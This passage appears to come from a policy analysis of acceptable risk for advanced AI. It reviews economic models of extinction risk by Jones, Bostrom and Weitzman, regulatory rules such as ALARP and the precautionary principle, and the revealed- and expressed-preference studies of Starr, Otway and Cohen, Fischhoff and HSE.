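An analyst could apply the rule from the previous section, benefit divided by harm, to human extinction. At $13.2 million per death, the harm from eight billion deaths would be about $106 quadrillion, or about 900 times the world's yearly economic output. A model that brings $1 billion of benefit a year would then be acceptable under this rule if its yearly chance of killing everyone were no more than 1 in 106 million.

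The $13.2 million figure is a poor guide here, though. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks that individuals take with their own lives. A roofer who accepts extra pay for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death can expect his children to live on if he dies. No labour market offers a job that risks everybody's life, so wages can't show what people would want in return for taking that risk.

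People also disagree about the size of the loss. Using the value of a life estimated for factory workers in Ahmedabad would make the loss about twenty times smaller. Kent estimates that it might be ten million times larger if future generations count as much as people alive today. The limit would then fall to about 1 in 10¹⁵. People who agree on every fact about the AI model could therefore apply the same rule and get limits that differ by a factor of about 200 million.

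### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

The economist Charles Jones compares whole futures instead of pricing a single release. In the main model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, advanced AI raises the growth of consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year. But at the moment society starts to use it, there is a one-off chance, δ, that it kills everyone. Society should accept the risk if

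welfare without AI < (1 − δ) × welfare with AI.

The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI). If AI would make the future 25% better, the limit is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%.

How much better the future would be depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

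Jones starts from the value Americans put on a year of life, about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. With γ at 2, a year of life with infinite consumption is worth seven times today's yearly consumption, barely more than the present six. He discounts the future at 1% a year and assumes that 1% of people die each year, so all future years together count as 50. With infinite consumption, the future would therefore be worth 7 × 50 = 350 years of today's consumption. The future is worth 325 with ordinary growth and about 342 with AI, which gives a risk limit of 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%.

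Longer lives change the limit much more than wealth does. If AI also halves the death rate, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years, the future is worth about 458, and the limit rises to 29%. Jones writes that extra years of life are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, and in his model they don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

| How fast consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
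|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the results for γ at or near 1 unappealing. If γ is exactly 1, the model implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He points out that much of economics uses values above 1.

In a simpler version of the model, each year of AI use carries a risk of extinction. If that risk is 1%, the cost of another year is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, so the cost rises until it equals the gain. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction reaches one in three. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years and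 the total chance is 4%. But if the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% from the start, and society should never use the AI. Jones writes that the 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so a regulator could not take a limit from this version without much better estimates.

The model also leaves out important options. In the model, society either uses AI now or never uses it, although Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the technology is safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include growth without AI and the safety progress that a pause or investment could bring.

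### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much society should spend on making advanced AI safer if companies will build it whatever economists conclude. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

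In Jones's formula, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three quantities: how well spending reduces the risk, how large the risk is, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. He first tries cautious values. If a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, the risk is 1%, and remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the ratio is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

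Jones's fuller model starts with a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's national output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This remaining risk is the model's cost-benefit threshold, and it is so high mainly because Jones assumes that half the original risk can't be removed at any price.

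He then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For example, if the starting risk of extinction in his main case were 0.1%, society should accept that risk and spend nothing to reduce it.

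### Counting only the people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a far higher limit by asking when launching a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would be best for people who already exist. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

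In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or in other words x < 97%.

If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

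The 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it improves people's chance of surviving the launch by more than it costs them in ordinary deaths. His formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

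where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. Putting in different speeds of safety progress gives these thresholds:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Launch once the risk is down to |
|---|---|
| none | 97% |
| 1% | 69% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1% |

Even if only people alive today count and medicine is this good, the acceptable risk drops to a few per cent when safety research is fast. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about nine years.

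In Bostrom's model, discounting later years of life by 3% a year makes longer waits worthwhile, and so does assuming that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. A better quality of life after the launch favours a shorter wait. The old and the sick would want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system in front of them, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

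Haggstrom replies in *Full speed ahead!* that a launch would need the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. This seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the surgery analogy, because a patient decides for herself whether to have the operation. Haggstrom also thinks that ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He may well be right, but he offers no survey, and some people who are already dying might accept it.

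Another objection concerns how the formula adds people up. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at the launch, so the formula would justify killing just under 97% of humanity for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Jones acknowledges that his model also treats the death of a tenth of the population like a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower his limits on acceptable risk.

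The simplest objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it leaves out future generations, whom Haggstrom and many others care about. One reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complex ethics, a single caucus in a "moral parliament", and that it is worth working out what each part implies. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that nobody should use 97%, or even 19%, as a threshold without considering the other parts.

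### Counting everyone who might ever live

If what matters is the whole future of humanity, the main harm from delaying the launch another year becomes the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause first. The deaths of people before the launch are still a loss, but a tiny one compared with losing all the generations still to come.

Bostrom's waiting model can show the difference if we replace the yearly death rate with h, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and ignore the small loss from enjoying the benefits a few years later. People should then wait until the AI risk falls to h ÷ (h + r), where r is the yearly rate at which that risk falls. The table uses an invented value of 1 in 10,000 for h and assumes that the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

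| Who counts | Launch once the risk is down to | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 19% | about 9 years |
| All future people | about 1 in 1,050 | about 60 years |

With an h of 1 in a million, the threshold would be about 1 in 105,000. Someone who cares about the distant future would therefore set a limit hundreds or thousands of times stricter than someone who cares only about people alive today, even though both use the same risk estimates.

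Jones gets a similar result by discounting the future less. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and no gain in life expectancy, his limit is 7.1%. The discount rate and the death rate here add up to 2% a year. If they added up to 0.1%, his formula would give a limit of about 0.7%, and the limit approaches zero as the combined rate does.

But he also finds that the limit rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate and the future counts for more, because all the later generations would live longer too. This result assumes that the choice is between building AI now and never building it. If a safer AI could provide the same medicine 50 years later, nearly all of those generations would still get it, and the argument for accepting a 91% risk would fail.

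The value of future lives can also outweigh every other consideration. In 2013 Bostrom wrote, in a passage that Haggstrom quotes, that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies a future of at least 10¹⁶ lives. A government that took the figure literally would have to let a hundred million of its citizens die to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million.

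Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, consider this a reason to keep such arguments out of public policy. They argue that democratic governments cannot demand extreme sacrifices from the people who elect them, and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's figure of 15.8% is consistent with their view, since he calculates it without giving any weight to future generations. The figure rises to 29.5% when he adds a future population only as large as today's.

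### Weitzman's theorem

The analysis so far has assumed a very large but finite loss. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published an argument about climate change, known as the "dismal theorem", in which the expected loss has no limit.

Scientists can learn little about extreme events. They estimate the range of possible outcomes from a limited number of observations, so they are unsure how wide the range is. Once they allow for that uncertainty, very bad outcomes become much more likely than under a normal bell curve. The probabilities still shrink as the outcomes get worse, but slowly, which statisticians call a fat tail.

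Weitzman then adds the standard economic assumption that each unit of consumption is worth more the less people have. As consumption approaches zero, the value of one more unit rises without limit. If that value rises faster than the probability of such low consumption falls, the expected value of a little extra security in the future is infinite, and people today should give up almost everything to get it.

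A simpler example with deaths shows how the expected loss can keep growing as larger disasters are included. Suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and each disaster ten times as deadly is a fifth as likely. The 1,000-death disaster adds one expected death a year, the 10,000-death disaster adds two, and the contribution keeps doubling from there. If the calculation stops at a disaster that kills a billion people, the total is 127 expected deaths a year, and that disaster accounts for about half of them. If each disaster were instead a twentieth as likely as the one before, the contributions would halve each time and the total would never reach two. When the tail is fat, as in the first case, the answer depends heavily on the worst disaster included, which is also the one with the least evidence.

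Critics challenged the assumption about consumption. William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and that people don't behave as if a tiny chance of ruin were infinitely bad. If they did, they would spend nearly everything on preventing asteroid strikes. Robert Pindyck pointed out that the expected loss is finite if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit. In that case, a fat-tailed distribution doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin-tailed one.

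Weitzman anticipated part of this by suggesting a limit on how bad an outcome can be, linked to something like the value of a statistical life for the whole of civilisation. This makes the expected loss finite, but the result depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit, and nobody knows the right place. For AI, the death of everyone now alive is a natural limit if only they count, but if future generations count too, the limit could be almost anywhere. Jones's models never produce an infinite loss because he gives extinction a finite value. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any threshold based on a single figure for the loss, but it doesn't prove that society must avoid AI regardless of the benefits.

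### The sceptics' case

Sceptics regard this arithmetic as a trick that lets the size of the disaster make up for the lack of evidence that it will happen. Homeland Security Newswire published a version of this complaint, which cites as a model of good practice the 1942 calculation that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The physicists investigated a specific mechanism instead of multiplying a guessed probability by eight billion lives.

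Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmental claims of catastrophe, want analysts to examine how a disaster would actually happen and what assumptions lie behind precise-looking figures. They also think extinction is the wrong standard. They cite a 2025 study by the research institute RAND that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads. A threshold that covered only extinction would therefore ignore a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

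The objection is strongest when the probabilities are very small. Under Bostrom's 2013 estimate, anyone who says a project lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million can argue that it should take priority over saving a hundred million people. No test could confirm or refute a reduction that small, so money would go to whoever claimed the largest reduction.

Defenders answer that their case doesn't depend on such numbers. Jones's spending model uses a risk of 1%, and he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His results also depend on the probability, because the best level of spending falls to zero when the risk is small and hard to reduce. The sceptics can reply that the survey only collects guesses, and the earlier section on expert judgement gave reasons to agree with them.

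Defenders also say that refusing to estimate a probability doesn't remove the need for one, since a government that ignores a danger acts as if its probability were close to zero. They are right that governments need some estimate, but that doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. The 1942 example supports the defenders more than the sceptics suggest, because the physicists could do a calculation that settled the matter before the test. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a superintelligence, so following the physicists' example would mean not launching one until somebody can.

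### Rules that avoid the multiplication

If the expected loss is too uncertain to use, a regulator can set a fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, such as 1 in a million a year, and weigh costs and benefits only for risks below it. The upper limit in an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") scheme works this way. No promised benefit, however large, can then justify a risk above the ceiling, and the regulator doesn't have to put a price on extinction.

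A regulator still needs a basis for choosing the ceiling, and a ceiling on AI risk alone can increase the total risk of extinction. Suppose a model adds a 2 in a million yearly chance of extinction but helps to prevent pandemics that would otherwise carry a 5 in a million chance. A ceiling of 1 in a million on AI risk would block the model and leave humanity in more danger. A ceiling on the total risk from all causes would avoid this, but the regulator would need to estimate every other extinction risk as well.

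Precautionary rules shift attention from the size of the risk to who has to prove what. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, describes versions of different strength:

- **Weak.** Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
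- **Strong.** Under the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists signed in 1998, the proponent of an activity bears the burden of proof.
- **Super-strong.** The activity must stop until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

Taken literally, the super-strong rule sets the threshold at zero. Kaivanto notes that it requires more certainty than a criminal conviction does. It also gives no clear guidance if delay could cause serious harm, as Bostrom argues it would. The strong rule is more workable, but someone still has to decide how much proof is enough.

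Kaivanto prefers the weak version. In his model, a regulator compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If the expected loss from blocking is much lower, the regulator should block, and if the expected loss from allowing is much lower, it should allow. In between, it should wait and monitor, for example by permitting trials of limited size and length. The width of this middle range depends on how well the evidence separates safe systems from dangerous ones. If it can't separate them at all, the middle range disappears and the regulator picks whichever error has the lower expected loss. For extinction, that choice again depends on how large the loss is.

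A regulator can also test each option across many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed this approach, called "robust decision making". In the invented example below, a successful release counts as 100 and extinction as −1,000. Tests catch a dangerous system 95% of the time, so the option that relies on them averages −50 in the last future.

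| Option | AI is safe already | Two years of work make it safe | Nothing makes it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Wait two years, then release | 90 | 90 | −1,000 |
| Wait, then release only if tests pass | 85 | 85 | −50 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The analyst works out how far each option falls short of the best option in each future, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is 100 for never releasing, 1,090 for releasing now and 50 for waiting for the tests, so the analyst chooses to wait, without having to estimate how likely each future is.

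The result does depend on how bad extinction is. If it counted as −3,000, the tests would leave an average loss of 150, and never releasing would be the better choice. The two options are equal at −2,000, when extinction is 20 times as bad as success is good. Tests that caught 99% of dangerous systems would move that point to −10,000. People who disagree about the value of the future may still be able to agree on a release if the tests are good enough, unless one of them thinks the loss is infinite, in which case no test would satisfy that person.

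## How is acceptable risk read from what people already do?

Using revealed preferences, an analyst can avoid most of the pricing that a cost-benefit analysis requires. If millions of people keep skiing, flying and using electricity even though these activities kill some of them, the analyst infers that they accept the risk in return for the benefit.

While a technology is new, its death rate shows only what happened to the first users. Over the following decades, some people give the technology up because it is too dangerous, others demand safer designs or stricter laws, and eventually few people want to pay for further improvements. The analyst treats the level at which the risk settles as society's balance between safety and benefit. Society hasn't lived with advanced AI long enough to reach that balance, so a regulator would have to take the level from older activities.

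### Starr's study of 1969

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to turn this reasoning into general laws. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he started from the premise that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". Otway and Cohen's critical review of his work, *Revealed Preferences* (1975), quotes his assumptions that national accident records show consistent patterns of deaths from technology and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept in future.

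Starr divided activities into voluntary ones, which people choose for themselves, and involuntary ones, where an authority or society at large determines the options. He classed hunting, skiing, smoking and flying private planes as voluntary, and motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards as involuntary.

He measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure. For example, if a million hunters each hunt for 100 hours a year and 100 of them die doing so, the risk is one in a million per hour.

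Starr measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For a voluntary activity he used what the average participant spent on it, and for an involuntary one he used its contribution to a person's income. He put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, almost a quarter of national output per head. To get that figure, he asked how much output would fall without electricity, given that about 35% of the country's energy went into generating it.

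When he plotted risk against benefit, the accepted risk seemed to grow roughly as the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much to people could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. Miners' accident rates also seemed to rise roughly as the cube of their hourly wage.

The voluntary and involuntary activities fell on separate curves. At the same level of benefit, people accepted voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

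Starr also thought that people psychologically measure other risks against the risk of dying from disease. If about one person in a hundred dies each year, mostly of disease, that risk is roughly one in a million per hour. As driving and flying became safer, more people took them up, and by the time nearly everybody travelled by car, the risk of driving had levelled off close to the risk from disease. Starr took this to be society's true judgement of acceptable risk.

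A regulator could use such results to set a limit for a new technology. Starr linked conventional power stations to about four deaths a year for every million kilowatts of capacity. The argument is that if society has accepted those deaths in return for electricity, it should also accept a million-kilowatt nuclear station that kills no more than four people a year on average.

Starr's thousandfold gap applies to each hour of exposure, so it has to be converted before it can be used to set a yearly limit. Suppose skiing carries a risk of one in a million per hour and living near a power station carries a risk of one in a billion per hour. Someone who skis for 50 hours a year has a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. The station's neighbour is exposed for all 8,760 hours and has a yearly risk of about 1 in 114,000. The skier's risk is 1,000 times the neighbour's per hour, but only about six times the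 neighbour's per year.

### What happened when Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis

Starr attached caveats to his results, but other writers began to treat them as something like laws of human behaviour. Otway and Cohen, who worked on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, suspected that the mathematics was too neat to be right. They used a computer to find the curves that best fitted Starr's data.

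A miner's whole wage can't be payment for danger, because people in safe jobs get paid too. Otway and Cohen therefore subtracted the value of a miner's ordinary work, which they put at about $2.00 an hour in 1967, and counted only the remainder as the benefit. This pay for danger rose roughly in proportion to the risk, so the cube law no longer held.

Suppose a job with no danger pays $2.00 an hour, one mine pays $2.50, and a second mine, with 73% more accidents, pays $3.00. The second mine's total wage is 1.2 times the first's, and 1.2 cubed is about 1.73, which matches the cube law. But the pay for danger has doubled from $0.50 to $1.00, so if that is the benefit, risk has grown slightly more slowly than the benefit.

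Other evidence suggested that danger did not determine miners' pay. Large coal mines generally paid better than small ones, although small ones had more accidents. In 1971, Connolly and Mazur added data from other kinds of mining and from several American states, and found no justification for a third-power relationship between risk and pay, or for any relationship.

For Starr's wider set of activities, the best-fitting exponent was 1.8 for voluntary risks and about 6 for involuntary ones. A small change in an exponent makes a large difference to the risk that a regulator would allow:

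| Relationship | Exponent | Accepted risk if the benefit doubles | Accepted risk if the benefit grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr's law | 3 | 8 times higher | 1,000 times higher |
| Miners, pay for danger only | about 1 | 2 times higher | 10 times higher |
| Voluntary activities | 1.8 | 3.5 times higher | 63 times higher |
| Involuntary activities | about 6 | 64 times higher | 1 million times higher |

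The new exponents also undermine the thousandfold gap. If the curves for voluntary and involuntary risks have different slopes, the gap between them changes with the benefit. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, a thousandfold gap at one level of benefit would shrink to about 54-fold if the benefit doubled, and would vanish if the benefit grew about fivefold. Otway and Cohen accept that people probably care whether they chose a risk and can control it, but consider any specific ratio speculative.

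Otway and Cohen don't offer their exponents as better laws than Starr's. The involuntary curve originally had four points, but Starr had placed the one for natural hazards arbitrarily, because a flood has no benefit. That left three points, and moving any one of them would change the slope considerably. The electricity point could easily move, because Starr valued electricity at $1,000 per person, while the whole output of the electricity, gas and sanitary services industries came to only about $100 per person. Otway and Cohen don't claim that either figure is correct, but under the cube law a tenfold change in the benefit changes the accepted risk by a factor of 1,000, as much as the supposed gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

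They also doubted that people use disease risk as a yardstick for acceptable risk. Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation while car travel grew about sevenfold, so more people may have driven simply because they could afford a car.

The basic idea still holds after the re-analysis, since people surely do accept more danger for a larger benefit. But a regulator can't use the curves to calculate a limit, because equally reasonable ways of analysing the same data give answers that differ by orders of magnitude.

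### Asking people instead

Accident records show what risks people live with, but not whether they are content with them. In 1978 the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested this in "How Safe is Safe Enough?" by measuring expressed preferences, which are what people say they would accept.

The 76 participants were members of a civic organisation in Oregon, the League of Women Voters, or husbands of members. They rated 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, smoking, surgery, handguns, pesticides, vaccinations and nuclear power. Some rated how much each one benefited society, and the others rated its risk of causing deaths. They gave 10 to the least beneficial or least risky item and 20 to an item that seemed twice as beneficial or risky.

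Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each activity was acceptable. Participants who thought it too high said how many times safer the activity would have to be, and those who thought it needlessly low said how many times riskier it could be. The researchers divided the perceived risk by this adjustment to get the acceptable risk. An activity with a risk score of 40 that had to be twice as safe would have an acceptable risk of 20.

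Participants said the activity should be safer in half of their judgements, that its risk was about right in 40%, and that it could be riskier in 10%. This is a problem for Starr's method, which treats the existing level of risk as the accepted one. If these participants were typical, people had been living with many risks they had not accepted in any strong sense.

The study also gave Starr some support. Perceived risk was only weakly related to perceived benefit, but acceptable risk increased with benefit. That relationship was modest, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

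Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people take it voluntarily and whether science understands it. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences in the ratings. "Dread" was high for risks that can kill many people at once, that are usually fatal, and that people fear at a gut level. "Unknown risk" was high for risks that are new, involuntary, slow to appear and poorly understood. The ratings helped predict how much risk people would accept for a given benefit, and they cover qualities that the number of deaths and the amount of money don't capture.

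Dread could also explain Starr's gap. He classed airline travel as involuntary, and an airline accident can kill hundreds of people together, while skiing and hunting accidents mostly kill one at a time. People might tolerate less risk from airlines because the accidents are larger, whether or not flying is voluntary.

### The replication

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with the same 30 activities and almost the same questions. They recruited 83 Americans through an online labour market in August 2013 and excluded eight who were not reading the instructions.

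People ranked the activities in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978, with a correlation of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks. Dread and unfamiliarity still explained perceived risk, but dread had become more important. Whether a risk was voluntary and controllable also contributed more to dread than before.

The ratings can be compared with Starr's groups. Each scale below runs from 1 to 7, and a higher number means that a risk is more involuntary, kills more people at once, or is more dreaded.

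| Activity | Starr's group | Involuntary | Kills many at once | Dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | voluntary | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Smoking | voluntary | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | involuntary | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Commercial aviation | involuntary | 2.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Electric power | involuntary | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The participants placed motor vehicles and airlines nearer the voluntary end of the scale, although Starr had put them in the involuntary group. All three of his involuntary activities also scored higher than skiing and smoking for killing many people at once, so his data can't separate the effect of choice from the effect of large accidents. Nuclear power, which critics of new technology often compare with AI, scored high for being involuntary (5.1), killing many at once (6.0) and dread (5.3).

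Two other results changed. Participants now said that an activity should be safer in only 26% of their judgements, and that its risk was acceptable in 66%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is most likely because many of the activities had become safer. American deaths from firearms, for example, fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. The 1978 participants may also have been stricter than the average American, because the League attracted liberal, environmentally minded people. The later results fit Starr's picture of gradual adjustment better than the 1978 results do, since they suggest that people complained less as risks fell. They also mean that the adjustment was far from finished in 1978, and that an analyst working then had no way to tell.

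A bigger problem for Starr was that acceptable risk no longer increased with benefit. The correlations were −0.12 and −0.19, too close to zero to be meaningful in a sample this size. Some answers were also strange. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score of all 30 items, yet on average wanted them to be hardly any safer. Those who had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer. A few extreme answers could produce such a figure in a group of 33 people, but it still shows that surveys, too, are an imperfect measure of preferences.

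The participants also disagreed with one another about how much safer each activity should be. Their agreement was between 0.21 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone ranks the activities identically), compared with 0.50 in 1978. So a single level of risk that "society accepts" is an average over people who want quite different things.

### How Britain's safety regulator used everyday risks

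The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used a looser version of the method when it proposed limits for nuclear power stations in the late 1980s. It looked at the risks people already lived with at work and at home and chose round numbers close to them, without fitting any curves.

HSE looked at dangerous jobs and set its upper limit for workers at a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000. This was the most that British workers ordinarily accepted, and only a few groups, such as deep-sea fishermen, faced more.

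People living near a plant have not chosen its risk and are not paid to take it, so HSE made their upper limit ten times stricter than the one for workers. That limit, 1 in 10,000 a year, was close to the average risk of dying in a road accident. For the lower limit of 1 in a million a year, HSE pointed to risks people take with little thought, such as those from gas and electricity in the home.

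HSE and Starr agree that people deserve more protection from a risk they did not choose, but HSE's factor is ten and Starr's is 1,000. Some of the difference arises because HSE sets its limits per year, while Starr measured risk per hour of exposure. A worker is at the plant for perhaps 2,000 hours a year and a neighbour may be at home for all 8,760, so HSE's limits differ by a factor of about 44 per hour. That leaves a gap of more than twentyfold. If HSE had divided the workers' yearly limit by 1,000, the limit for neighbours would have been one in a million, which is HSE's lower limit.

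The limits also depended on the choice of comparison. HSE based its limit for workers on some of the most dangerous jobs in the country. A regulator who started from office work would have set a far stricter limit, and could have claimed just as truthfully that it reflected what workers accept.

HSE called risks below the upper limit "tolerable" rather than acceptable. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) explains that people accept a tolerable risk until a better trade-off becomes available. This fits the 1978 survey, because someone can keep using electricity while believing that it should be safer. This distinction also explains why HSE combined the limits with ALARP, since a regulator that keeps pressing for less risk doesn't have to assume that society has already struck the right balance.

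### Did people know what they were accepting?

A death rate shows what risk people accept only if they knew roughly what the risk was. Suppose skiers believe that their sport carries a 1 in 10 million risk of death per hour, when the true figure is 1 in 1 million. Their choice to ski shows that they accept the risk they think they are taking. Someone who judged their preferences from accident statistics would wrongly conclude that they accept ten times that risk.

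People do make errors of this kind. *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (Cole and Withey, 1981) reviews experiments in which participants compared causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. Participants could reliably pick the more common of two causes only if it killed more than twice as many people as the other. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones.

These errors bias the method in opposite directions. The statistics exaggerate how much risk people accept when they underestimate a common danger, and make them look more cautious than they are when they overestimate a rare one. Very small risks are especially hard to judge. In *Risk Within Reason* (1990), the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi write that people have great difficulty telling a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times larger. Limits for catastrophes are usually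 in that range or below it.

Starr recognised part of the problem when he discussed a war as one of his examples of involuntary risk. He warned that authorities or dogma can distort the public's acceptance of a risk. If a government persuades people that a danger is small or necessary, their acceptance partly reflects how persuasive the government was.

### Could they have refused?

People's acceptance of a risk is also weak evidence that they find it acceptable if they had no alternative. Cole and Withey point out that modern society is built around cars and electricity, so individuals can't easily do without them in the short run. For the same reason, even asking what people would pay to keep such services involves "an element of implied coercion".

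Fischhoff describes two people who live beside the same polluting plant. One is a middle-aged worker who chose the house because it was cheap and close to work. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. They face the same yearly risk, and anyone inferring acceptance from accident statistics would count both as accepting it. HSE's comparison with dangerous jobs has the same weakness, since some people who work at sea may live in towns with no other employer.

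Fischhoff and colleagues argued in their 1980 guide that behaviour also doesn't reveal a fixed limit on risk, because people choose between alternatives. Fischhoff later gave the example of a driver who overtakes a slow car to save time, but on another day delays a trip home until well after the bars have closed to avoid drunk drivers.

### Did the market or the government work?

Individual choices can produce a socially acceptable level of risk only through an institution, usually a market or a government. In a labour market that works well, employers have to pay more for dangerous jobs, which gives them a reason to make the jobs safer. The Cato Institute's *Safety at Any Price*, an argument for flexible regulation, holds that workers in a fully functioning market earn enough extra to make them willing to bear the risk. It adds that this fails when people are misinformed about a danger,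 or when those who create a danger don't pay for the harm it does to others.

Dangerous work does pay extra, and economists use that extra pay to estimate the value of a statistical life. But small coal mines with lower wages and more accidents are hard to explain if pay simply compensates for danger. This problem is more serious for involuntary risks, because a power station doesn't have to negotiate with each of its neighbours. For those risks, the method instead assumes that voters and regulators eventually force the risk down to an acceptable level.

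Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, examines Zeckhauser and Viscusi's claim that this system is deeply flawed. She asks whether officials overreact to unlikely but frightening dangers, such as nuclear accidents and chemical disasters, and do too little about voluntary risks. If they do, part of Starr's thousandfold gap is a political mistake, and a regulator who copied it would repeat the mistake. If instead the public wants more protection against disasters, officials are right to provide it. Accident records can't show which explanation is correct, because the number of deaths would be the same under both.

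### Does past acceptance make a risk right?

Even if people were informed, free to refuse and well governed, their past choices might be a poor guide to a new technology. Otway and Cohen call the assumption that past choices still apply "Past is Prologue" and find it most plausible over short periods. Technology changes what people want and know, so they may decide differently with better information. People also take risks for prestige or excitement, and a method that counts only deaths and dollars leaves out these reasons.

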